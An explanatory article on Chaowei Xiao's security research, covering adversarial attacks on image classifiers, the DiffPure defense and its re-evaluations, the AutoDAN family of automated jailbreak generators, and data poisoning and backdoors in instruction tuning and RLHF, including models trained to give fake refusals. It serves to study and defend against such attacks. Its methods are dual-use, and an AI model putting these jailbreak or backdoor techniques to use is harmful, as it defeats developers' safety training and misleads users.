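# Chaowei Xiao on jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and the security of LLM agents

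## Who is Chaowei Xiao, and how do his attacks and defenses for image recognition work?

Chaowei Xiao is a computer scientist who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, and how to stop them. He earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and, in 2020, a doctorate at the University of Michigan, then worked as a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Arizona State University's faculty profile, *Chaowei Xiao*, lists him among the new hires of 2021–22. He then spent two years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and many web pages still place him there, but his homepage lists him as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University and a faculty researcher at NVIDIA. He has also co-authored work on AI for science, such as MoleculeSTM, a model that matches the structures of molecules to written descriptions. Many readers will know him for AutoDAN,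 a program that writes prompts to get around chatbots' safety training. His broader aim, according to his homepage, is AI with "both practical robustness and provable guarantee", both of which he first pursued in image recognition.

### Fooling a classifier

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The usual way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. A common limit is 8/255, so no color value can change by more than 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255.

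In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute that gradient directly, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense. It is the most important test of a defense because real attackers can also read the paper describing it. Researchers score defenses by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

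Perturbations computed for digital images tend to fail in the street, where distance, angle and light keep changing. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Xiao, addressed that problem in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They collected images of a sign under varied conditions, added synthetic distortions, and searched for one pattern that would fool the classifier across the whole set. A mask confined the pattern to patches that could pass for graffiti. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labeled it a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, as the attackers intended, in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The team had white-box access to a classifier it had trained itself, so the experiment did not show that a commercial car would have run the stop sign. Barncard (2020) reports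 in *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* that one of the group's signs is now in the Science Museum in London.

Xiao's other attacks from this period made adversarial examples faster to produce or widened what an attacker could alter. AdvGAN (2018) trained a neural network to produce the perturbations, so each new adversarial example needed one quick pass through the network instead of a new search. Spatially transformed examples (2018) moved pixels slightly instead of changing their values, a kind of change that a budget like 8/255 does not measure well. MeshAdv (2019) altered the shape or surface texture of a three-dimensional model so that images rendered from it fooled the classifier. In 2021 Xiao and colleagues designed physical objects that both a self-driving system's camera and its LiDAR, a laser scanner, would miss; a year earlier, the security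 researcher Somesh Jha had suggested to Barncard that cars check one sensor against the other.

### How DiffPure works

The standard defense is adversarial training, or training the classifier on adversarial examples. It works, but mostly against the kind of attack used in training. Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to clean each input before it reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that creates pictures by removing noise step by step. Xiao is the fourth of the paper's six authors. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defense for images.

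DiffPure first drowns the perturbation in noise:

x(t∗) = √α(t∗) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t∗)) · ε

Here xₐ is the attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise. The time t∗ is between 0, when no noise has been added, and 1, when the image is pure noise. The quantity α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) measures how much of the image remains at time t, and β(s) sets how fast noise is added.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues used a diffusion model from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). Its β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, on images whose values run from −1 to 1, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). At t∗ = 0.1 the integral is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α ≈ 0.896. The image therefore has a weight of √0.896 ≈ 0.947, and the noise a weight of √0.104 ≈ 0.322.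 On this scale an 8/255 perturbation is about 0.063, which shrinks with the image to 0.059. Typical noise at any one pixel value is thus about 41 brightness steps, more than five times the 8 steps by which the attacker could have changed it.

DiffPure then runs the clock back from t∗ to 0 in steps of h = 0.001, which makes a hundred steps for CIFAR-10. Each one computes

x(t − h) = x(t) + ½β(t)h · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

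where z is fresh noise and s, the score, is the output of the trained network: an estimate of the direction in which a picture at that noise level becomes more probable. The first term in the bracket undoes the shrinking. The score pulls the picture toward the kind of image the network saw in training, which contained no attacks, and the last term keeps the path random. What comes out goes to an ordinary classifier.

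Choosing t∗ is hard because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also wipes out the object. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, raising t∗ from 0.075 to 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for most CIFAR-10 tests at the 8/255 budget and 0.15 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

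A defense like this is awkward to attack, but that doesn't make it strong. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through all hundred steps, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Earlier papers on purification avoided the problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats the gradient as the solution of a second differential equation. The method starts with the purified image and the gradient there, then solves for both together from time 0 up to t∗, recomputing what backpropagation would have stored. This keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps. Because the purifier is random, they also averaged each gradient over 20 draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

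With those gradients they ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 512 test images. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy with a common classifier, WideResNet-28-10. The reported gain over the best comparable adversarial training was up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 on ImageNet, the latter with the classifier DeiT-S (43.18% against 35.50%). DiffPure's reported advantage was larger on attacks that a defense had not prepared for. A classifier trained against the 8/255 type of attack scored 4.8% against spatially transformed examples, Xiao's earlier invention, while DiffPure scored 55.0%.

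Nie and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Purification is too slow for real-time use, such as in a car. One CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 processor with purification and 0.055 seconds without it. The method also cannot handle corruptions that change an image's colors, because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

### Why the theorem protects no single image

The DiffPure paper also proves that as more noise is added to both clean and attacked images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, only shrinks. The theorem is about populations of images, rather than individual ones, and it doesn't establish how close the two distributions are at t∗ = 0.1.

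If an attacker shifts all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, each shift is about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. But the attacker chose the shifts to work together, unlike the random noise. Measured along the attacker's direction, the shifts add up to 0.059 × √3,072 ≈ 3.3, while the noise's standard deviation is still about 0.322, so the gap is about ten standard deviations. Anyone who knew the direction could tell the noised attacked image from the noised clean one almost every time, so the noise leaves plenty of signal for a neural network to react to.

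A second gap is that the theorem takes the attacked population as given, whereas an adaptive attacker picks each image after studying the purifier. Even complete convergence would only make attacked images as safe as clean ones on average, and the defended classifier already mislabels about 11% of clean images. Another theorem in the paper bounds the distance between the purified image and the original. That bound contains the entire perturbation plus terms that grow with t∗, so it is tightest when no purification happens. This is a reason to keep t∗ small, but it isn't evidence that purification works.

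Much of the measured robustness seems to come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic equivalent, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests a white-box attack on a purifier made predictable, and concludes that such defenses evade effective attack directions without really purifying perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond across an image and reports a compatible finding, that they mostly smooth a perturbation into a consistent direction and seldom restore the original response.

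### What better attacks found

The first serious problem came from the adjoint method. Its gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is only as accurate as the numerical solver, and an attack that uses a slightly wrong gradient makes a defense look stronger than it is. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD at the 8/255 budget, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Here too, AutoAttack was weaker than surrogate-gradient PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60%.

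*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) targets the same weakness differently. It stores the intermediate images and backpropagates through one segment at a time to limit memory use. It also adds a second objective at many points in the denoising process, pushing each partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising phase, so that useful gradients do not have to pass through thousands of network layers. Compared with the best earlier attacks, it cut robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet.

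Later measurements have mostly settled near Lee and Kim's number. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, gives DiffPure 45.83% under PGD with full gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, list it at 51.25% under a shorter attack with approximate gradients, and in the same comparison three adversarially trained classifiers score between 64.95% and 66.01%. On its home ground, then, DiffPure's lead over adversarial training has become a deficit. (It is also the ground that adversarial training prepares for, so the comparison does not settle the matter of unfamiliar attacks.)

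These scores still overstate the defense's robustness in one respect, because they mostly rest on a single random purification of each attacked image. An attacker who fails at a login screen can submit the same image again and get new random noise, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer*. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, accounted for such repeated attempts in the most thorough re-evaluation so far, after fixing gradient errors they found in earlier attack code. With one purification per image, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This fell to 17.19% when the attacker won if at least one of ten purifications failed. Classifying each image by a vote across its ten purified copies raised accuracy to 39.45%, a real gain for a simple change, though the tests used only 256 images.

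Kassis and colleagues' explanation is that the score network is itself a neural network that an input can manipulate, so an attack that backpropagates through the whole system makes the purifier produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Nie and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2022 by attacking the diffusion model alone, and found that this did less damage than attacking the full system (85.04% robust accuracy against 75.91%). But that attack only tried to make the purifier's output differ from its input, and didn't use the classifier to find which differences would cause errors.

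Kassis and colleagues broke the voting defense with a different kind of perturbation. They spread smooth, low-frequency changes over neighboring pixels, which noise masks poorly, and constrained them by a measure of visible similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel. DiffPure's robust accuracy under voting dropped to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet. Because the attack was not held to the 8/255 limit, it does not refute DiffPure's original score under that limit. But it does undercut the main argument for DiffPure, that purification protects against unforeseen threats.

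Newer purifiers have much higher reported scores. TARO combines denoised estimates from several noise levels and repeatedly adjusts the image toward the result. Its strongest variant adds a learned model of perturbations, and Wesego and Rooshenas report that it scored 90.10% under the low-frequency attack, where a DiffPure variant scored 0%. There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The low-frequency test covered only 64 images. The plain two-scale version of TARO scored 88.27% under the main attack, which approximates the gradient, but 71.09% under a stricter one that follows the full purification path. An earlier purifier, MimicDiffusion, had a reported score of 92.67%, which Kassis and colleagues reduced to 2.73% under the ten-tries-style rule by computing its gradients properly.

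The most recent evaluation, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), from November, tests diffusion purifiers on web agents, AI systems that read and act on web pages. It attacks several purifiers with exact gradients through every denoising step. Four years after DiffPure, the measured strength of such a defense can still depend on how long the attack runs. On 20 shopping pages, a longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second's by only 2.5.

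DensePure, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, tries to avoid this cycle by certifying its predictions. It runs the reverse process several times from different random seeds, classifies each result and takes the majority label. It does this inside randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the size of the majority to compute a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer, apart from a small chance of statistical error. Later attacks cannot overturn this guarantee, but Kassis and colleagues object that certificates of this type cover only small perturbations, measured by their total Euclidean length, and need thousands of samples per image. A perturbation that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 at which Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure under that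 measure.

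## How does AutoDAN write jailbreak prompts, and how well do they work?

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions on stealing someone's identity. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer such a request anyway. The first jailbreaks came from ordinary users of ChatGPT. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells the model to play an assistant without rules. Prompts like this are readable English, but somebody has to write each one by hand, and developers can block the ones that circulate.

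In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the job with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the harmful request. It then uses the gradient to pick tokens to swap, much as an image attack uses it to adjust pixels, until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting suffixes are gibberish, and that gives them away. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens of a text, each in light of the tokens before it, then

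perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above a set threshold. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports perplexities of roughly 460 to 1,530 for GCG's prompts, depending on the model under attack, and 23 for a handwritten DAN prompt.

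AutoDAN was an attempt to generate jailbreak prompts as readable as DAN without a person writing them. Xiaogeng Liu, who worked with Xiao at Wisconsin, is the first of the paper's four authors, and Xiao is the last.

### Breeding a prompt

AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores them, and breeds the next generation mostly from the higher-scoring ones. GPT-4 creates the first generation by writing many reworded versions of one handwritten jailbreak that already works in some settings.

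The fitness score of a prompt J for a request Q is the log-likelihood that the target model will open its reply with a fixed agreeing sentence, made of the tokens r₁, …, rₖ:

S(J) = log P(r₁, …, rₖ | J, Q)

Scores are never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The agreeing sentence stands in for the harmful answer, because nobody can specify in advance the exact answer to every request.

The top 10% of prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never gets worse. To fill the other places, AutoDAN draws parents at random from the scored prompts, with probabilities given by a softmax:

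P(i) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ)

For example, suppose three prompts have hypothetical scores of −1, −2 and −4. Their exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to about 0.522, so the prompts' chances of selection are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Because the score is the logarithm of a probability, exponentiating it recovers that probability. If one prompt makes the agreeing sentence twice as likely as another does, it is therefore twice as likely to become a parent. The third prompt still has a small chance of selection, which preserves some variety.

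Each parent then has a 50% chance of crossover. The program cuts it and another parent at up to five points between sentences, and a coin toss decides which child gets which piece. Each child then has a 1% chance of mutation, in which an LLM rewords it.

Swapping whole sentences doesn't change the wording inside them, so AutoDAN also searches over words, running five word-level rounds for every round of crossover. It scores each word, except very common words and proper nouns, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. It then averages this score with the word's previous one, a step called momentum, to reduce the effect of a single lucky round. High-scoring words then tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 iterations.

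AutoDAN needs the probability that the target model assigns to the agreeing sentence, but it doesn't need gradients. Chatbot users normally can't see that probability, so Liu and colleagues treat AutoDAN as a white-box attack. They run it on open models and reuse the resulting prompts to attack closed ones.

An unrelated method from the same year is also called *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It does use gradients, and it starts without any known jailbreak. It writes a suffix one token at a time, from left to right. At each position it shortlists tokens by combining the gradient of the jailbreak objective with the model's estimate of which token comes next, then computes exact scores for the shortlist and samples one token from it. The choice depends mostly on the jailbreak objective when many words could plausibly follow, and on readability when grammar allows only one or two.

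### What the first experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested their AutoDAN on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, against three small open chatbots: Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2. Llama 2 was the hardest to jailbreak. The handwritten DAN prompt worked on 2.3% of requests to Llama 2 and on more than a third of requests to the other two. When every reply without a refusal phrase was counted as a success, AutoDAN's attack success rate on Llama 2 was 60.8%, compared with 45.4% for GCG. Both methods exceeded 97% on Vicuna and Guanaco.

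The perplexity filter separated them more clearly. AutoDAN's prompts had perplexities of 39 to 54, and the filter did not lower its success rate on any of the models. GCG fell to zero on Llama 2, but it kept 39.2% on Vicuna and 40.6% on Guanaco, so the filter is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. (GCG was also not designed to evade it. Zhu and colleagues tried a version of GCG with a penalty for high perplexity, and could not get suffixes that were both readable and successful.)

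Another defense has a second LLM paraphrase each prompt before it reaches the target. In a test on 100 requests to Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 6% and AutoDAN's from 97% to 68%. Paraphrasing usually removes GCG's meaningless suffix but preserves the meaning of AutoDAN's prompts.

AutoDAN's readable prompts also transferred better to other models than GCG's did. Prompts optimized on Llama 2 succeeded on 72.9% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 13.7% for GCG's, and on 65.8% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 16.5%. They rarely worked on stronger targets. Prompts optimized on Vicuna succeeded on only 6.4% of requests to Llama 2, and the success rate against GPT-4 was below 1%.

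Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on Llama 2, adding its parts one at a time. A plain version that started from an ordinary instruction and swapped in synonyms had a success rate of 27.3%. Starting from DAN raised that to 41.5%, LLM rewording to 56.2%, and the word-level search to 60.8%. So the human-written prompt and the LLM's rewording contributed far more than the hierarchical search, the paper's main technical novelty. The full method took about 12 minutes per request on one high-end processor, compared with 15 for GCG.

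### When does a jailbreak count as a success?

The keyword test checks a response for listed refusal phrases, but their absence is poor evidence that the response is harmful. A model can avoid every listed phrase and still produce nonsense or go off topic. The test also counts a full answer as a refusal if the model adds that the activity is illegal.

Liu and colleagues knew this, so they also asked GPT-4 whether each reply essentially answered the question. By that measure, AutoDAN scored 65.6% on Llama 2. They also compared both judges with the majority view of five people on 50 replies that GCG had obtained from Llama 2. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 90% of the replies, and the keyword test agreed with them on 76%. But GPT-4 overstated the success rate, counting 24% of the replies as successes where the people counted 14%. The keyword test also counted 14%, because its errors canceled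 out.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated judges then in use significantly overstated jailbreaks' success, partly because prompts that got around safety training also tended to make models less capable. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be less true of newer models.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a common test for attacks, with 400 text requests and a judge trained for the purpose. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, against 69.9% for refusal keywords. More recently Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied several judges to the same attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. One was an LLM following StrongREJECT's criteria, which reward specific and convincing answers. AutoDAN's success rates vary enormously across these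 tests:

| Test | Judge | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 97.7% | 60.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 91.7% | 65.6% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Trained classifier | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 100% | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | StrongREJECT criteria | 64% | 0% |

On Vicuna, HarmBench's lower figure mostly reflects its choice of requests rather than stricter judging. A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, and AutoDAN succeeded on 1% of those. On the 200 standard requests, which resemble AdvBench's, it succeeded 89.5% of the time.

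The sharp drop on Llama 2 needs another explanation, since Nguyen and colleagues got 4% even when they judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may be one cause. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without one, and they acknowledge that their search does poorly against a robust one. The rewording model may be another. AutoDAN had relied on GPT-4, but Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed LLMs inside attacks with the open model Mixtral to save money. The original 60.8% seems to have depended on favorable conditions, since in HarmBench AutoDAN did no better on Llama 2 than simply asking (0.5% against 0.8%).

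Nguyen and colleagues' study is small, and they claim no statistical significance, but its baselines help show how much AutoDAN adds. Vicuna gave answers that passed the StrongREJECT-style judge on 24% of requests without a jailbreak and 64% with AutoDAN, so AutoDAN doesn't account for the full 64%. On the newer Qwen3-8B, AutoDAN raised the rate from 0% to 46%.

They also sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 a hundred times. For half of the requests, at least one reply passed the same judge, though the figure was 42% in an informal check by hand. AutoDAN had scored zero with one final reply per request. As with DiffPure's repeated purifications, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

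### From one prompt to a library of strategies

AutoDAN derives all its prompts from a single starting prompt. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces that prompt with a library of strategies that the program discovers on its own. Xiao is again the last author. The new attack is black-box, because it needs only the text that the target model outputs.

An attacker LLM writes a prompt, the target replies, and a scorer LLM rates how harmful the reply is. The program first repeats this many times on 50 requests and keeps a log. It then picks two log entries at random. If the second scored higher, a summarizer LLM identifies how its prompt differs from the first and stores the difference as a strategy, with a name, a definition and an example.

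The program stores each strategy under a numerical representation of the reply that the weaker prompt received. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that improved on it and keeps those with the largest gains. If the best one raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker uses it directly. If the gains were 2 to 5 points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If they were below 2, the program instructs the attacker to avoid those strategies and invent a different one.

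AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by HarmBench's judge. Across eight models it averaged 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, the next-best method. This is a gain of 24.6 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative increase ("74.3% higher"). Once the library existed, a successful attack took about 7 queries on average, compared with more than 50 for two earlier methods in which an LLM writes the prompts.

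The program was tested on the same HarmBench requests it had practiced on for five rounds. But Liu and colleagues gave the rival methods the same total number of iterations and report a drop of less than 4% on requests from other datasets, so practice probably explains little of the result.

The quality of the answers is a bigger concern. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 over all requests. Even if every failed attempt scored 0, the 57.7% counted as successes averaged at most about 0.43, so many of them must have been vague or unconvincing.

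*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the strategy library but uses more computation for each attack. Its best-of-N method writes N prompts from the same retrieved strategies, tries them all on the target and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its beam search method looks for combinations of strategies. It tests several strategies individually, extends each of the best with every other strategy in a pool, one at a time, then keeps the best combinations and repeats.

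| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best of 8 | Beam search, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao credit beam search's lead to strategies that reinforce one another, but some of its advantage on o4-mini may just come from sending more prompts. Best of 8 sends the target eight prompts per turn. As the beam search algorithm is written, a width of 8 requires a pool of at least nine strategies, so the first extension alone sends at least 64 more prompts after the initial eight.

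### Newer models and defenses

A model trained to resist one attack can still be vulnerable to a later one. After Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, AutoDAN succeeded on 17.0% of requests to it, compared with 75.0% for a similar model without that training. AutoDAN-Turbo later scored 83.4% on the same GCG-trained model. AutoDAN-Turbo scored only 1.6% on Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but Claude's interface also had filters that testers could not remove, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the model's training alone.

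The newest model Liu and Xiao tested is o4-mini, from April 2025, which is old by late 2026. Evidence on more recent models comes from other attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks rarely worked on Claude models but sharply worsened the results of some competing models.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed, each from a different company. The strongest family was tree-of-attacks, in which an attacker LLM writes variations of promising prompts and discards the rest. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1.

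These rates are low compared with AutoDAN-Turbo's 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, although the requests and judges differ. Even so, about 690 of the requests succeeded against Fable 5.1. The rates may also understate what a better attacker could do, since tree-of-attacks averaged 26.0% in the 2024 tests where AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 57.7%.

### Other work on jailbreaks

Xiao has also co-authored other studies of jailbreaks. Cognitive Overload (2023) showed that models' safeguards could fail when a request was hard to process, for example because it was in a less familiar language or used veiled expressions. A study of how people write jailbreaks, led by Zhiyuan Yu, won a distinguished paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Yu's team classified prompts found online and asked volunteers to write their own, and some people with no expertise succeeded. For models that accept images as well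 as text, JailbreakV-28K (2024) provides 28,000 test cases, many of which check whether jailbreaks written for text-only models still work. AdaShield (2024) defends such models against harmful instructions hidden in images by adding a protective prompt to the input, without retraining the model.

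## How can models and agents be corrupted through the data they learn from or read?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data that a model will later learn from or read, possibly while the model is serving someone else. Jailbreaking a chatbot, by contrast, requires the attacker to send it a prompt. A poisoning attacker often aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

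LLM agents give attackers more places to put such data. An LLM agent is a language model that uses tools, memory and outside data to carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or updating a patient's record. Emails, web pages and stored notes reach the model as text, and the model may treat any of it as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. Xiao has co-authored papers on attacks through training examples, human preference data, agents' memories and web pages.

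### Poisoned training examples

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The datasets are small by the field's standards, and many rely on volunteers, so one dishonest contributor can supply a meaningful share of the examples.

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested what an attacker could do by controlling 1% to 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples. Xiao and Tom Goldstein jointly supervised the work. The paper's program, AutoPoison, takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to mention a brand name, and has GPT-3.5 answer the combined text. It then pairs the answer with the original instruction alone. The result looks like a normal training example with a slightly odd response.

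Models trained on the mixture mentioned McDonald's when answering unrelated questions, and did so more often as the poisoned share rose. One put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. A second version of the attack taught models to give plausible excuses for not answering harmless questions, such as how airplanes fly. Larger models of the same family learned to mention the brand more readily. But Llama 2 was less affected than two older models of similar size when the poisoned share was 5% or less.

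The poisoned data was hard to detect. The fake refusals had a lower average perplexity (3.68) than the clean responses (3.90), so a perplexity filter would let them through. Shu and colleagues also found that poisoning barely changed the models' scores on standard tests, though the MMLU result is weak evidence of this. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the model they tested scored about 25%, no better than guessing, both with and without poisoning.

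Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, planted a backdoor by altering about 1% of the training data for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker rewrites only the instruction that accompanies a review, leaving the review and its correct label unchanged. To find an effective wording, Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT six examples with the labels reversed and asked for the instruction most likely to produce those labels. A model trained on examples that paired this instruction with one label tended to give that label whenever the instruction appeared, regardless of the review's content.

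The attack succeeded on an average of 95.4% of test inputs across four datasets, compared with 46.0% for the best older method, which altered the texts themselves. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by less than a percentage point. Xu and colleagues report that further training the backdoored model on other data did not significantly reduce the attack's success rate, although in one case it fell from 99.3% to 78.9%.

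*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation*, from Xiao's group, proposes a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. As *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) describes it, the defender retrieves clean examples and places them beside the user's query, so that the model has correct answers to imitate. Xu and colleagues tried the idea on the largest Llama 2 model, with two clean examples for each possible label. These are the attack success rates:

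| Llama 2 70B | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base model with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat model | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat model with demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The demonstrations help, but even the best combination leaves a backdoor that works on up to 42% of inputs. The defender also needs examples that are known to be clean. The method suits classification because a handful of examples can cover every possible answer, which isn't possible for an open-ended chatbot.

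### A backdoor used for protection

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which allows an attacker to supply some of the training data. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could undo much of GPT-3.5's safety training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), with Xiao as last author, propose a defense against such attacks called BackdoorAlign in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*.

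The provider adds 11 examples of harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data. Each example begins with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. Fine-tuning links the string to safe behavior, just as it would link a trigger to harmful behavior in an attack. The provider then inserts the string before every later conversation, without showing it to the customer.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B failed to refuse 94.9% of harmful test questions. BackdoorAlign reduced this to 3.6%, close to the original model's 3.3%. The same 11 examples without the secret string reduced it only to 34.9%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, BackdoorAlign reduced the rate from 75.6% to 14.9%, well above the original 5.5%. These rates are based on checking answers for refusal phrases, which is a crude test, but GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the answers were moved in the same direction.

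BackdoorAlign's advantage over plain safety examples was smaller when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries. In that setting, it lowered Llama 2's rate from 72.0% to 10.6%, while plain safety examples lowered it to 22.6%.

BackdoorAlign works only if the provider controls both the fine-tuning and the deployed model. Someone who runs an open model themselves can leave out the string, and without it the attack success rate on the protected Llama 2 was 26.2%. The string must also stay secret, since an attacker who knew it could design training data to break its link to safe answers.

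### Poisoned preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A reward model R learns to score responses so that its scores predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The developer then trains the LLM to produce responses that score highly, so a dishonest annotator can change the standard the LLM learns from without writing any responses.

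Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, used this to make a model's replies longer, which matters because customers often pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, finds pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. It keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from an unpoisoned reward model, so that reversing the preference does less damage to safety training. It then reverses the preference in the pairs with the largest difference in length.

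Reversing 5% of the labels raised the average reply length from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of prompts got a longer reply. Reversing the same number of labels, chosen at random from the eligible pairs, raised the average to only 74. In a backdoor version, the poisoned model gave longer replies to 70% of questions that began with a certain common word and to 54% of other prompts. The share of harmful replies rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, although the abstract describes the original safety performance as unharmed.

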